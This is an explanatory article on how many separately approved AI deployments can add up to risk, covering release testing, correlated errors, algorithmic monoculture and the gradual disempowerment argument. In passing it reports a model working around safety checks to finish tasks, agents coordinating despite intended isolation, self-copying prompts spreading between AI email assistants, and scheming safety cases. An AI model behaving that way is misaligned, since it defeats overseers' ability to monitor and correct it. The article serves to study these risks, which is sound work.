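# Cumulative delegation to AI systems that each pass safety testing

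## Delegation to AI and what approval before release checks

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system do a task or make a decision that a person would otherwise have handled. A hospital delegates when it uses software to sort X-rays by urgency, and a bank does when it uses a language model to answer customers' complaints. Cumulative delegation is the total amount delegated across many systems, organisations and years. Developers and regulators mostly approve AI systems one at a time, so people seldom decide how much to delegate in total.

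Some researchers think a society could lose the ability to oversee and correct its own institutions through many such approvals, even if none is dangerous alone. They call this gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step and humans lose influence over the economy, culture and states without any sudden takeover. Whether this can happen is an open question, as is whether limits on automation, laws that require a human decision, or monitoring of the total amount of delegation would prevent it.

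### Four degrees of delegation

In a hypothetical case, a woman receives a monthly housing benefit, and her declared income does not match her tax record. If the tax record is right, the agency has overpaid her by 80 euros a month for a year, or 960 euros in total. The agency has to decide whether to cut the payment and ask for the money back.

At the lowest degree of delegation, the system advises. It shows a caseworker the mismatch, perhaps with a guess at the cause, and the caseworker telephones the woman, looks at her payslips and decides. At the next degree, the system proposes for confirmation. It drafts the whole decision, a reduction of 80 euros and a repayment of 960, and the caseworker presses a key to accept or reject it. If the system acts unless stopped, the same decision goes out by letter after five working days if the caseworker has not objected. If it acts alone, the letter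 goes out within seconds, and an official looks at the case only if the woman appeals.

The sums and the wording of the letter could be the same at every stage, but who has to act changes. If an overworked caseworker never opens the file, the woman keeps her money as long as the system only advises or proposes, but she loses 960 euros once the system acts unless someone stops it.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, use a similar scale of delegated authority in their review of AI agents, systems that use a model to take actions as well as produce text. It runs from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct changes in the outside world. They also consider how long a system's task and permissions last, and how directly its actions affect things that are hard to reverse. A system that checks one claim and stops has less delegated authority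 than one with standing permission to re-check every claimant each month, even if both act on their own.

The degree of delegation depends on how the model is deployed. Zhu and Cai divide a working system into four parts: the model, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and permissions (the "harness"), the environment in which it acts, and the person or institution that delegates. The benefits agency could run the same model at any of the four degrees by changing a permission in the harness. The woman whose payment is at stake is not one of the four parts and delegated nothing. According to Zhu and Cai, people in her position therefore need their own channels for being notified, challenging decisions and getting a remedy.

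### Oversight, and the person's place in the loop

Oversight is the ability of people to know what a system does, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. An agency that can switch off its benefits system but cannot tell which letters contained errors has little oversight. Timing also matters, because a correction that reaches the woman after she has lost her flat is a poor one.

Writers on automation often describe a person's role in relation to a loop, the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop when nothing takes effect until she acts, as with a system that advises or proposes. She is on the loop when the system acts by itself while she watches and can intervene, like the caseworker who has five days to object. She is out of the loop when the decision takes effect without human involvement.

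These terms describe a person's place in the process but don't specify how effective her oversight is. A caseworker who confirms 400 proposals a day is formally in the loop, but she might not notice that the tax record belongs to another woman of the same name. One reason to doubt that she would is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence that should lead people to reject it. Zhu and Cai similarly call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

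### How a developer approves a release

Per-release approval is a decision to release one model or system, based on tests of that model or system. For the most capable AI models, the developer usually makes this decision itself, under a safety framework it has written and published.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the procedure in unusual detail. Anthropic, an American AI developer, publishes a system card with each new model to report its tests, safeguards and release decisions. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are versions of the same model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for individuals and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

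Before testing, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines levels of capability at which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Two of them concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known kinds of these weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. A model reaches another threshold, for research, if it could replace or dramatically speed up the work of a large team of top researchers in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

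Anthropic tests several copies of a model, called snapshots, saved while it is still in training. These include a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is. Anthropic bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots.

The biology results were mixed. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic counts as notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts average 0.221. But the biologists who tried to plan attacks with the model's help gave that help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. No expert in these exercises has yet rated a model equal to a world-leading specialist.

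The developer then compares the results with the thresholds. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 as a precaution, because it finds it hard to say with full confidence where that threshold lies. It concludes that the model falls short of CB-2 because the model's new ideas are weak, its strategic judgement is poor, and it makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. On research, Anthropic sees no sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI progress that it could attribute to AI, and it does not think the model is close to replacing its senior researchers.

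Anthropic tests its models for bad behaviour as well as capability. The main test for bad behaviour is an automated audit, which *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes as putting a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on this audit than one recent Claude model and better than two others. Anthropic also monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around safety checks to finish a user's task. The company has raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

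Anthropic bases its safeguards on these judgements. For a model at CB-1, it uses filters to screen conversations as they happen, controls who may bypass the filters, rewards people who report ways around them, and secures the model against theft. With these safeguards in place, it judged the remaining risk of catastrophe from known weapons to be low but not negligible, and released the model.

Other developers use similar procedures. Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026) describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which a model's capability tier determines which controls must be in place before further development or deployment. When OpenAI's model Astra reached the "Critical" tier for cybersecurity, the company delayed parts of the release by several weeks and limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to vetted users. Anthropic documents its risk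 assessment in a companion framework, which it uses to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act.

### One model, at one time, under stated conditions

Each such approval applies to one model as the developer tested it, with a particular set of safeguards, and the next model gets a separate approval. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 on biological and chemical risk. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up*. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that the company again judged the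 high-stakes risks from misalignment to be low for the November pair.

Developers often assess a new model by comparing it with an older one. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded in May that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. It reasoned similarly in the *System Card* (2026) for each of Claude Sonnet 5, in June, and Claude Opus 5, in July. This makes sense for weapons risks, because an attacker gains little from a new model that is no better than one already on sale. But the comparison covers only capabilities, and two equally capable models can differ greatly in how much work people hand to them, for instance because one is cheaper.

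Outside tests have an even narrower scope. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 before its release and used five tasks to examine whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR stated that it was not checking compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds or assessing the model's alignment. Careful testers limit their claims in this way, and the limits are not a flaw in the work.

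Suppose the benefits agency builds its claims checker on an approved model. Testing before release cannot establish who will eventually use the model, since the agency may not have thought of the project yet. The developer partly controls what the model is used for, because Anthropic publishes a usage policy that forbids some uses and sets requirements for high-risk ones. Within those rules, the customer decides how much to delegate. Sean Heintz, a software developer at Clio and an early tester of Opus 5.5, told Help Net Security, in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), that he chose to give the model a large engineering task and leave it running overnight. It worked unattended for over 18 hours, and he was pleased with the result.

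The tests also do not measure how many other organizations already rely on the same model. The tax office that supplies the woman's income record might use it, and so might the tribunal that hears her appeal. And if the agency's caseworkers gradually stop working out entitlements by hand, no test of the model would detect the change, because it happens in their office over several years.

Anthropic's procedure goes beyond individual models in two places. First, the company regularly publishes risk reports that, by its own account, cover all its models together. The latest, from August 2026, covers its models and actions up to 15 July. These reports leave out other companies' models. Second, Anthropic's account of misalignment includes heavy reliance among the conditions under which a misbehaving model could do catastrophic harm, along with wide access to sensitive assets and the ability to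 act on its own and conceal it. Reliance on a model that behaves well is a separate matter.

### The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Specialists in safety engineering have questioned whether tests of a model can justify its release even on the developer's own terms. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims at odds with its developer's intentions. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months.

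Barrett and colleagues conclude that "product assurance", meaning evidence from tests of the model itself, cannot alone justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm. Aviation, car-making, nuclear power and medical devices also require assurance of the process and the organisation. The paper describes four ways a case built only on tests can fail, and they hold that any one of these is enough to make it fail.

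Updates are the most concrete problem. Developers keep changing a model between major releases, and test results for one version can't be relied on for the next unless somebody controls the changes and repeats the tests. The reviewers cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 although the underlying product had passed validation. The testing equipment can also be faulty, or a model with access to it could tamper with it. Managers under commercial pressure may weaken the controls that the argument depends on if nobody has the authority to veto their decisions. The people who run the tests may also lack the competence to produce reliable results or the freedom to report mistakes.

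Barrett and colleagues also had trouble working out what the safety case covered. Google DeepMind had limited it to "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The published paper did not make clear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. When the stated conditions are this vague, an outsider cannot easily tell when a deployment no longer meets them.

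The review's findings call for some caution. The reviewers deliberately looked for flaws in the argument, a method they defend as a way to counter the author's own bias, and they had little contact with Google DeepMind. They could not determine whether the laboratory had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it as exploratory research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. They do not claim that severe harm will occur, and they say that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. The point about product assurance depends little on these details, because it rests on long practice in other industries, and the example of updates is hard to dispute.

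Barrett and colleagues want assurance to cover organisations, mainly the developer. A benefits agency that buys access to an approved model is a separate organisation, with its own software changes, pressure to save money, and caseworkers whom the developer has never met.

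## How deployments that each pass can add up to a risk

Separately approved systems can be safe as a whole. Suppose a government runs 200 AI systems, and each has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one serious accident that year is then at most 200 × 1/10,000, or 2%. This follows from a rule of probability called the union bound. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, whether the systems fail independently or all at once. So if the government accepts a 2% risk, the individual approvals show that the whole collection is safe enough.

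The argument depends on three conditions besides the approvals. Each figure must describe a system running alongside the other 199, but tests before release normally assess it on its own. The harm must come in separate accidents, and nothing worse must happen when several coincide. Someone must also add up the figures and compare the total with a limit. Where these conditions fail, harm can build up in four ways: simple addition, crossing a threshold, use of a shared reserve, or correlated failure.

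### Small harms and thresholds

In simple addition, each system does a little harm and the total harm is the sum. If each of 300 systems (another invented figure) wrongly demands money from two people a month, together they do so to 7,200 people a year. A good test of one system would find its two errors, but the tester might reasonably pass a system that makes two mistakes in 40,000 letters, because her results don't cover the other 299.

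The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined an extreme case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button, and each press increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small for any of them to notice. By the end, all the victims are in severe pain. Yet if only noticeable harms count, none of these "harmless torturers" has harmed anybody. Parfit rejected this conclusion, arguing that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if nobody could notice its individual effect.

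Tests can also miss small harms. An audit of 1,000 cases cannot reliably distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 2.1%, so a system that raises the error rate by a tenth of a percentage point will be recorded as having no detectable effect. If a thousand such systems are deployed, the total recorded harm will still be zero. As with Parfit's torturers, harms too small to detect individually can add up to a large one. The moral comparison is limited, however, because the torturers are taking part in torture, while software developers usually have no idea that they are contributing to a larger harm.

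A threshold is a point below which the total does little damage and above which it does a lot. Suppose a tribunal can hear 1,000 appeals a month, and each automated system in its area produces 90. Eleven systems produce 990 appeals, which the tribunal can hear on time. Adding a twelfth brings the total to 1,080, and the backlog grows by 80 cases a month while all twelve are running. Testing the twelfth system would show 90 appeals a month, the same as testing the first. Removing any one of the twelve would stop the backlog growing, so it would be odd to call the twelfth the dangerous one.

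The economist Alfred Kahn, in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966), explained how a market can produce a large outcome that nobody chose. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), he supposes that a hundred consumers each choose option x, and that the market thereby makes the large decision X. The same hundred people might not have voted for X if asked. Living Economics, a teaching site, applies the idea to transport. People chose cars and planes one trip at a time, and never got to choose between those and a railway with comparable investment. Only a government can offer people the large choice, and it often fails to because it lacks foresight or faces pressure from special interests.

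Buying an AI system is a small decision of this kind. An office manager compares one product with one way of working, and no step in the purchase requires anyone to consider how much of the state should run on such products. But Kahn's argument doesn't show that an outcome is bad just because nobody chose it, since the hundred consumers might still have voted for X.

### A reserve that many systems count on

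A shared reserve is a resource that several systems rely on in an emergency, each as if no other system needed it. For automated offices, the important reserve is fallback capacity, meaning the staff, skills, records and equipment needed to resume the work without the AI system.

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency with 2,000 caseworkers introduces 30 AI systems over eight years. In each approval file, the agency states that 50 caseworkers could take over the system's work if it failed. This is true every time, because the agency always has at least 50 caseworkers. Covering all 30 systems at once would take 1,500 caseworkers, which the agency could have supplied at the start. But the systems work well, so the agency stops replacing people who leave, and by the eighth year it has 400 caseworkers, enough to cover only eight failed systems at once.

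None of the 30 files contains a false statement. Even a realistic drill, in which the agency switches off one system for a day, would go well because 50 people would turn up and do the work. The agency would discover the shortage only by switching off more than eight systems at once, or by adding up the assumptions in its files.

Whether the shortage matters depends on whether the systems fail independently or together. Sharing a reserve is often sensible. If each of the 30 systems is down on 1% of days, independently of the others, the chance that more than eight are down on the same day is below 1 in 80 billion, and 400 caseworkers are plenty. But if all 30 run on one supplier's model, an outage at the supplier takes them all down at once, and the agency needs 1,500 caseworkers and is 1,100 short.

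The agency in this example lost its reserve because its systems worked well. Staff numbers may start to fall even before a system arrives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that once people expect AI to take over a task, employers will have less reason to train anyone for it and workers less reason to learn it, which the paper calls "anticipatory disinvestment". This is a prediction about incentives, not a measurement. If it is right, an approval file could overstate the available staff from the day someone signs it.

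### Ten offices and one model

Correlated failure is the failure of many deployments at once because they share a model, a supplier, data or an assumption. Suppose ten offices each award a grant, an applicant may try all ten, and each office's system wrongly refuses 5% of the people who qualify. Suppose also that 100,000 qualified people apply everywhere. (These numbers are invented too.)

If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten offices refuse the same person is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If the offices all use one model and give it the same application form, they can all refuse the same 5%.

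| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals at each office | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong refusals in total | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| People refused at least once | about 40,000 | 5,000 |
| People refused by all ten | almost certainly none | 5,000 |

A test at any one office gives a 5% error rate in both columns. To tell the two situations apart, someone would have to run the same applications through all ten systems and see whether the same people fail.

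The shared model also has an advantage here, because far fewer people are ever wrongly refused. Independent errors protect an applicant who needs only one acceptance, but they are much worse for one who needs a permit from all ten offices. About 40% of qualified people would be wrongly refused by at least one office, against 5% with a shared model.

So correlation is most harmful where people use one decision as a backup for another. Few people can apply to ten benefits agencies, but many can appeal if one rejects them. A tribunal that assessed appeals with the agency's own model would tend to repeat the agency's mistakes.

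### Algorithmic monoculture

When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) gives one reason it occurs: few organisations can afford to build their own systems.

A farm that grows a single crop could lose all of it to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or use a more accurate ranking from a common vendor. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate still available on its list.

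If both firms use the vendor's ranking, the firm that hires second gets the second name on the list. If it used its own recruiter instead, it could hire the recruiter's first choice whenever that person wasn't also the vendor's first choice. Under the model's assumptions, that candidate is better on average than the second name on an equally accurate list. A somewhat more accurate algorithm doesn't fully make up for losing this independent ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on ranking errors, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both used their own recruiters.

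A test of the vendor's algorithm would correctly show that it is more accurate than a recruiter, so every firm would be right to pass it. But the proof shows only that a loss is possible, and the losses in the examples are modest. In one example with three candidates, the hires are worth about 4% less than with recruiters. In another, with three firms, average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. One standard model of ranking errors produces no loss.

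*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines how often real job applicants are rejected for every position they apply for. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games, covering 4.2 million applications from about 3.4 million people to 156 employers. Of those who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none. The company's models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, and independent decisions at that rate would have rejected only about 3% of these people all four times. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. A more careful comparison, using each position's own rejection rate, also showed more blanket rejection than chance would produce.

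They then made the same comparison with data from an earlier experiment, in which economists had sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies that mostly didn't share a vendor. The pattern of rejections matched what would be expected if the companies decided independently. This suggests that sharing a vendor matters, although the two datasets also cover different jobs and measure success differently. Part of the effect may come from shared data, because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days.

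Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether the rejected people would have been good at the jobs, so the 4% is not a count of mistakes. When the researchers had 495 of the company's models score 939 applicants, every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. But an applicant needed 25 applications to get the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

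Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, used data with known right answers, so they could count mistakes. On one set of recordings of spoken commands, three commercial systems got 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have misunderstood 2.7% of the recordings, but they all misunderstood 12.9%. The same pattern appeared in all eleven datasets.

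They also looked at what happened when a company improved its system. Cases that every other system got wrong made up 27% of those with room for improvement but, on average, only 10% of the improvement. In one year, Amazon's system for judging the tone of reviews fixed 78 errors that both competitors also made, and introduced 78 new ones of the same kind. Its overall error rate fell, so a per-release test would have shown progress, but the number of cases all three systems got wrong stayed the same.

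*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that sharing training data reliably makes outcomes more alike. Results were mixed for systems that share a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt for particular uses, and depended considerably on the method of adaptation.

### Systems that act on each other's output

Deployments can also fail together without sharing a model or supplier, if one system acts on another's output. An agent that does well on correct inputs may do badly when another agent passes it a mistake. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments on this. Xie and colleagues studied six frameworks for collaboration between agents and found that one planted error could spread through messages until the agents settled on a false conclusion. Cohen and colleagues wrote prompts that copied themselves from one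 AI email assistant to another, like a computer worm. But Jamshidi and colleagues found that false statements faded as they passed along the chains of agents they tested, although some true information was lost too.

An individual agent's failures also bunch together. Yan and colleagues examined 9,017 decisions by agents on multi-step tasks, of which 270 (3%) were failures. Knowing about an agent's earlier failures improved predictions of later ones. The analysis is exploratory, but if it holds up, a supervisor who plans for an average failure rate of 3% will sometimes face several failures in quick succession.

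METR reported in August 2026 that agents had acted together even though their operators meant to keep them isolated from one another. Testing a single agent can show how it responds to the messages testers thought of sending, but it reveals much less about what a large group of agents would send each other.

### Do errors cancel, and do different suppliers help?

Errors do cancel when they are random and only the average matters. Suppose n forecasters make errors with the same variance σ² (a measure of their typical size, squared), and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is then

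σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging three forecasts removes two-thirds of the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, averaging three forecasts removes 53% of the variance. The same paper reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions. At that level, averaging the three removes only 15% of the variance, and averaging any number of models with equally correlated errors could not remove more than 23%.

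Majority voting among models can also fail when many of them make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong answer.

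Even when errors cancel out in an average, they may still harm individuals, because a person rejected by one company's model isn't helped by a fairer model at another company. Across all positions in the pymetrics data, the company's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio between these rates is 0.90, and American regulators may investigate when it falls below 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately, they found a significant disadvantage for Black applicants in 10.6% of positions.

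Using different suppliers helps somewhat, but their models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had been guessing. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. There is therefore little reason to expect the problem to fade as models improve.

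Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If all the firms used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere, because every firm would have the same list. When each firm picked a model at random, the figure was about 20%. If the firms' rankings were unrelated, it would have been 0.3%. Picking models at random therefore removed most of the overlap in rejections, but a good deal remained. Some of it is probably justified, since some people are unsuited to the job.

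Human decision-makers are not independent either. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two AI models and found that the dermatologists' successes and failures on the same images coincided more than the models' did. Replacing a group of like-minded officials with a shared model may change less than the table of ten offices suggests.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a more basic objection in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, which is that a shared algorithm may change who is left out but not how many (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper). If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one ranking or 90. With one ranking, a candidate who comes second at the first firm can still be hired by the next. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when there is only one algorithm to examine.

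This seems right for jobs, but it depends on the number of places being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan consider a rule under which firms hire everyone who scores above a set mark, but set it aside because it would mean that using different algorithms creates more jobs. A benefits law, however, works much like that rule. Everyone who meets the conditions is entitled to the money, and wrongly refusing one person doesn't free a place for another. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared ranking would probably exclude more people where everyone can choose the same winner, as with film awards, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later research.

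### When accumulation becomes dangerous

Small changes are usually harmless even when added together. Two hundred systems that each save a clerk ten minutes a day don't threaten anyone's control. The danger comes when many systems draw on the same limited resource, such as a tribunal's hearing days or a pool of trained staff, and their combined use gets close to the limit. The remaining margin can also shrink without any change to the systems, as it did when the benefits agency went from 2,000 caseworkers to 400.

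A safety margin that is large enough when systems fail separately may be far too small when they fail at the same time. The risk therefore depends on whether the systems share a model, whether they supply each other's inputs, and whether people rely on one to catch another's mistakes.

Such a problem can also go unnoticed for a long time. Toups and colleagues point out that decision-makers often can't see what the others decided, and that nobody is responsible for the people whom all of them fail. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that a shared algorithm may cause small, persistent losses without a sudden breakdown to draw attention to them.

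Discovering a problem late does more harm when the accumulated delegation takes longer to undo. The benefits agency's shortage would be an expensive nuisance if it could hire and train 1,100 caseworkers in a month. But if training took three years and the people who could provide it had already retired, the agency would have to keep using systems it knew were faulty.

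## The argument for gradual disempowerment, claim by claim

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud argue that whole societies, like the benefits agency without its trained caseworkers, could become unable to correct the systems they depend on. As a result, they say, people could lose control of their future. They published the argument in January 2025 and presented a shorter version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), that July at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

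The careers organisation 80,000 Hours restates the argument of Kulveit and colleagues as six claims, roughly as follows:

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, broadly serve human interests.
2. Several pressures keep them doing so, including votes, consumer demand and their own reliance on human labour and thinking.
3. If they rely less on people and more on advanced AI, they will serve human interests less well.
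4. AI may outcompete people for key roles, partly because it can pursue its instructions more ruthlessly, and this could widen the gap further.
5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to do the same.
6. People could therefore lose power gradually and perhaps permanently. In the extreme case, humanity could die out.

The first five claims are premises and the sixth is the conclusion. The premises are empirical, since they concern how institutions behave or would behave. The conclusion combines a forecast that people will lose power for good with a judgement that this would be a catastrophe. None of the six claims requires an AI system to deceive anybody or seek power for itself. People hand over the work because doing so benefits them at each step.

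Few critics dispute that societies broadly serve human interests. 80,000 Hours concedes that societies also produce wars and pollution, but points out that humanity has grown richer, more numerous and longer-lived. Disempowerment is the vaguer term. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework to define it clearly, even for military systems alone. Without one, it is hard to say how much influence people would have to lose for the conclusion to be true.

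### Earlier accounts of a slow loss of control

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two scenarios. In the first, AI makes society much better at pursuing things it can easily measure, such as reported crime or quarterly profit, and people slowly lose the ability to steer towards what they want but can't measure. In the second, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence, and these take over when many automated systems fail together. The 2025 argument by Kulveit and colleagues is closer to the first scenario. But Christiano traces the trouble to the goals developers are able to train into a system, while Kulveit and colleagues think it could arise even if every system did what its operator asked.

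Andrew Critch and David Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), treated AI risk as a problem of delegation and sorted cases by how many people delegate to how many systems. Critch and Stuart Russell, in *TASRA* (2023), described a scenario called the "production web", in which companies buy software that advises their managers and later replaces them. The most automated companies trade faster and increasingly with one another, until they are using up resources people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water, and nobody in particular is to blame. The production web is mainly about companies, and the 2025 argument adds reasons why governments and public opinion might fail to stop them.

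The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover, from "accumulative" ones. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises her main scenario, in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations slowly weaken society's resilience and together eventually set off a chain of events that ends in collapse. The outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear does not require a collapse, because the economy could grow and the offices could run smoothly while serving people less and less.

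### Explicit and implicit control

People control an institution explicitly when they act to influence it, for example by voting or by choosing one shop over another. They control it implicitly when it has to take account of them because it cannot function without their work. A car factory needs healthy employees who can read, so its owners benefit from hospitals and schools even if they care only about themselves. If machines replaced the employees, the owners would lose that reason to support hospitals and schools, though the former employees could still vote for them.

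Losing implicit control therefore matters only if explicit control can't make up for it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken both. Losing work would most obviously weaken people's control through purchases, because people who earn nothing have little to spend, which gives companies little reason to please them. The effect on votes is less obvious, because a government could in principle keep counting and obeying the votes of people whose work it doesn't need.

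In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud called liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that emerged because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. That is plausibly one cause, but fear of revolution and sincere belief in equal rights also contributed. Because liberal democracies copied one another, they can't serve as independent tests of which cause mattered most.

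Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, although most pensioners no longer work. But pensioners vote, and most workers have parents and expect to grow old. This apparent counterexample therefore shows that explicit control can protect a minority who don't work in a society where most adults do. States that live on oil money depend less on their citizens' work, so they are closer to the situation Duvenaud has in mind.

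*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the model and disputes only its starting conditions. These are reasonable to question, since replacing workers would do much less damage if institutions serve people mainly because of laws, habits and beliefs, and only slightly because they need workers.

### How people could lose influence over the economy

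80,000 Hours describes how the process might begin. A financial firm adopts AI trading systems that beat human traders. It makes money, so its competitors adopt them too. Nobody has lost any power yet, and the firm's directors have gained some. Years later, a board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI, and the share price plunges because the AI's strategy was better. The directors learn to stop interfering. People might notice only then that the systems have been pursuing measures of success that don't quite match what is good for people.

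The result could be mild or severe. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people decide how to use all of them. Thirty years later it produces 1,000, of which people control 200. Automated companies put the other 800 into chips, power stations and more automated companies. People are twice as rich as before, but their share has fallen from 100% to 20%. This is relative disempowerment. Now suppose the companies' demand for land and energy makes everything people buy five times as expensive. Their 200 units buy only what 40 used to, so they are worse off than at the start. This is absolute disempowerment, and at its extreme people could no longer afford to stay alive.

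*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares these ideas with three that the philosopher Adam Bales proposed in 2024. People suffer domination when AI systems actively exercise power over them, incapacitation when AI undermines their power to get what they want, and disenfranchisement when AI plays the key role in deciding humanity's future. The economy with 1,000 units and normal prices comes closest to disenfranchisement. The version with higher prices adds incapacitation. Neither version requires domination, because no AI system gives anyone orders.

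In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson asks who owns the 800 units. He calls these notes very rough, but they contain the most detailed objections so far. AI systems don't own property today. If they did all the work for no pay, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human, and capable AI could invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, Davidson expects competition to push those wages down towards the cost of running the systems, because people can quickly make more of them. Governments could also tax what was left. He agrees that most people own little capital and would be in trouble, but he thinks this leads to extreme concentration of wealth among humans rather than to all humans losing power.

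One answer from defenders of the argument is that people may own income without directing it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, yet the king has very little say over what it collects or how the government spends the money. A shareholder in a company whose AI reinvests every pound of profit could be in a similar position, although shareholders have more control than the king because they can sell their shares or vote for new directors.

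Another answer is that people who live entirely off investments are less secure than workers, because they depend on a state that keeps enforcing their property rights, while workers who lose their savings can earn more. AI systems that run companies could also blur the line between investing in the business and spending on their own goals, which would make their share hard to see and tax.

These answers show that ordinary people could lose a great deal. They don't yet explain how the largest owners would also lose control, unless the AI systems that manage their wealth stop serving them. Davidson's argument seems stronger when only the economy is considered.

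### How much of the work AI would take over

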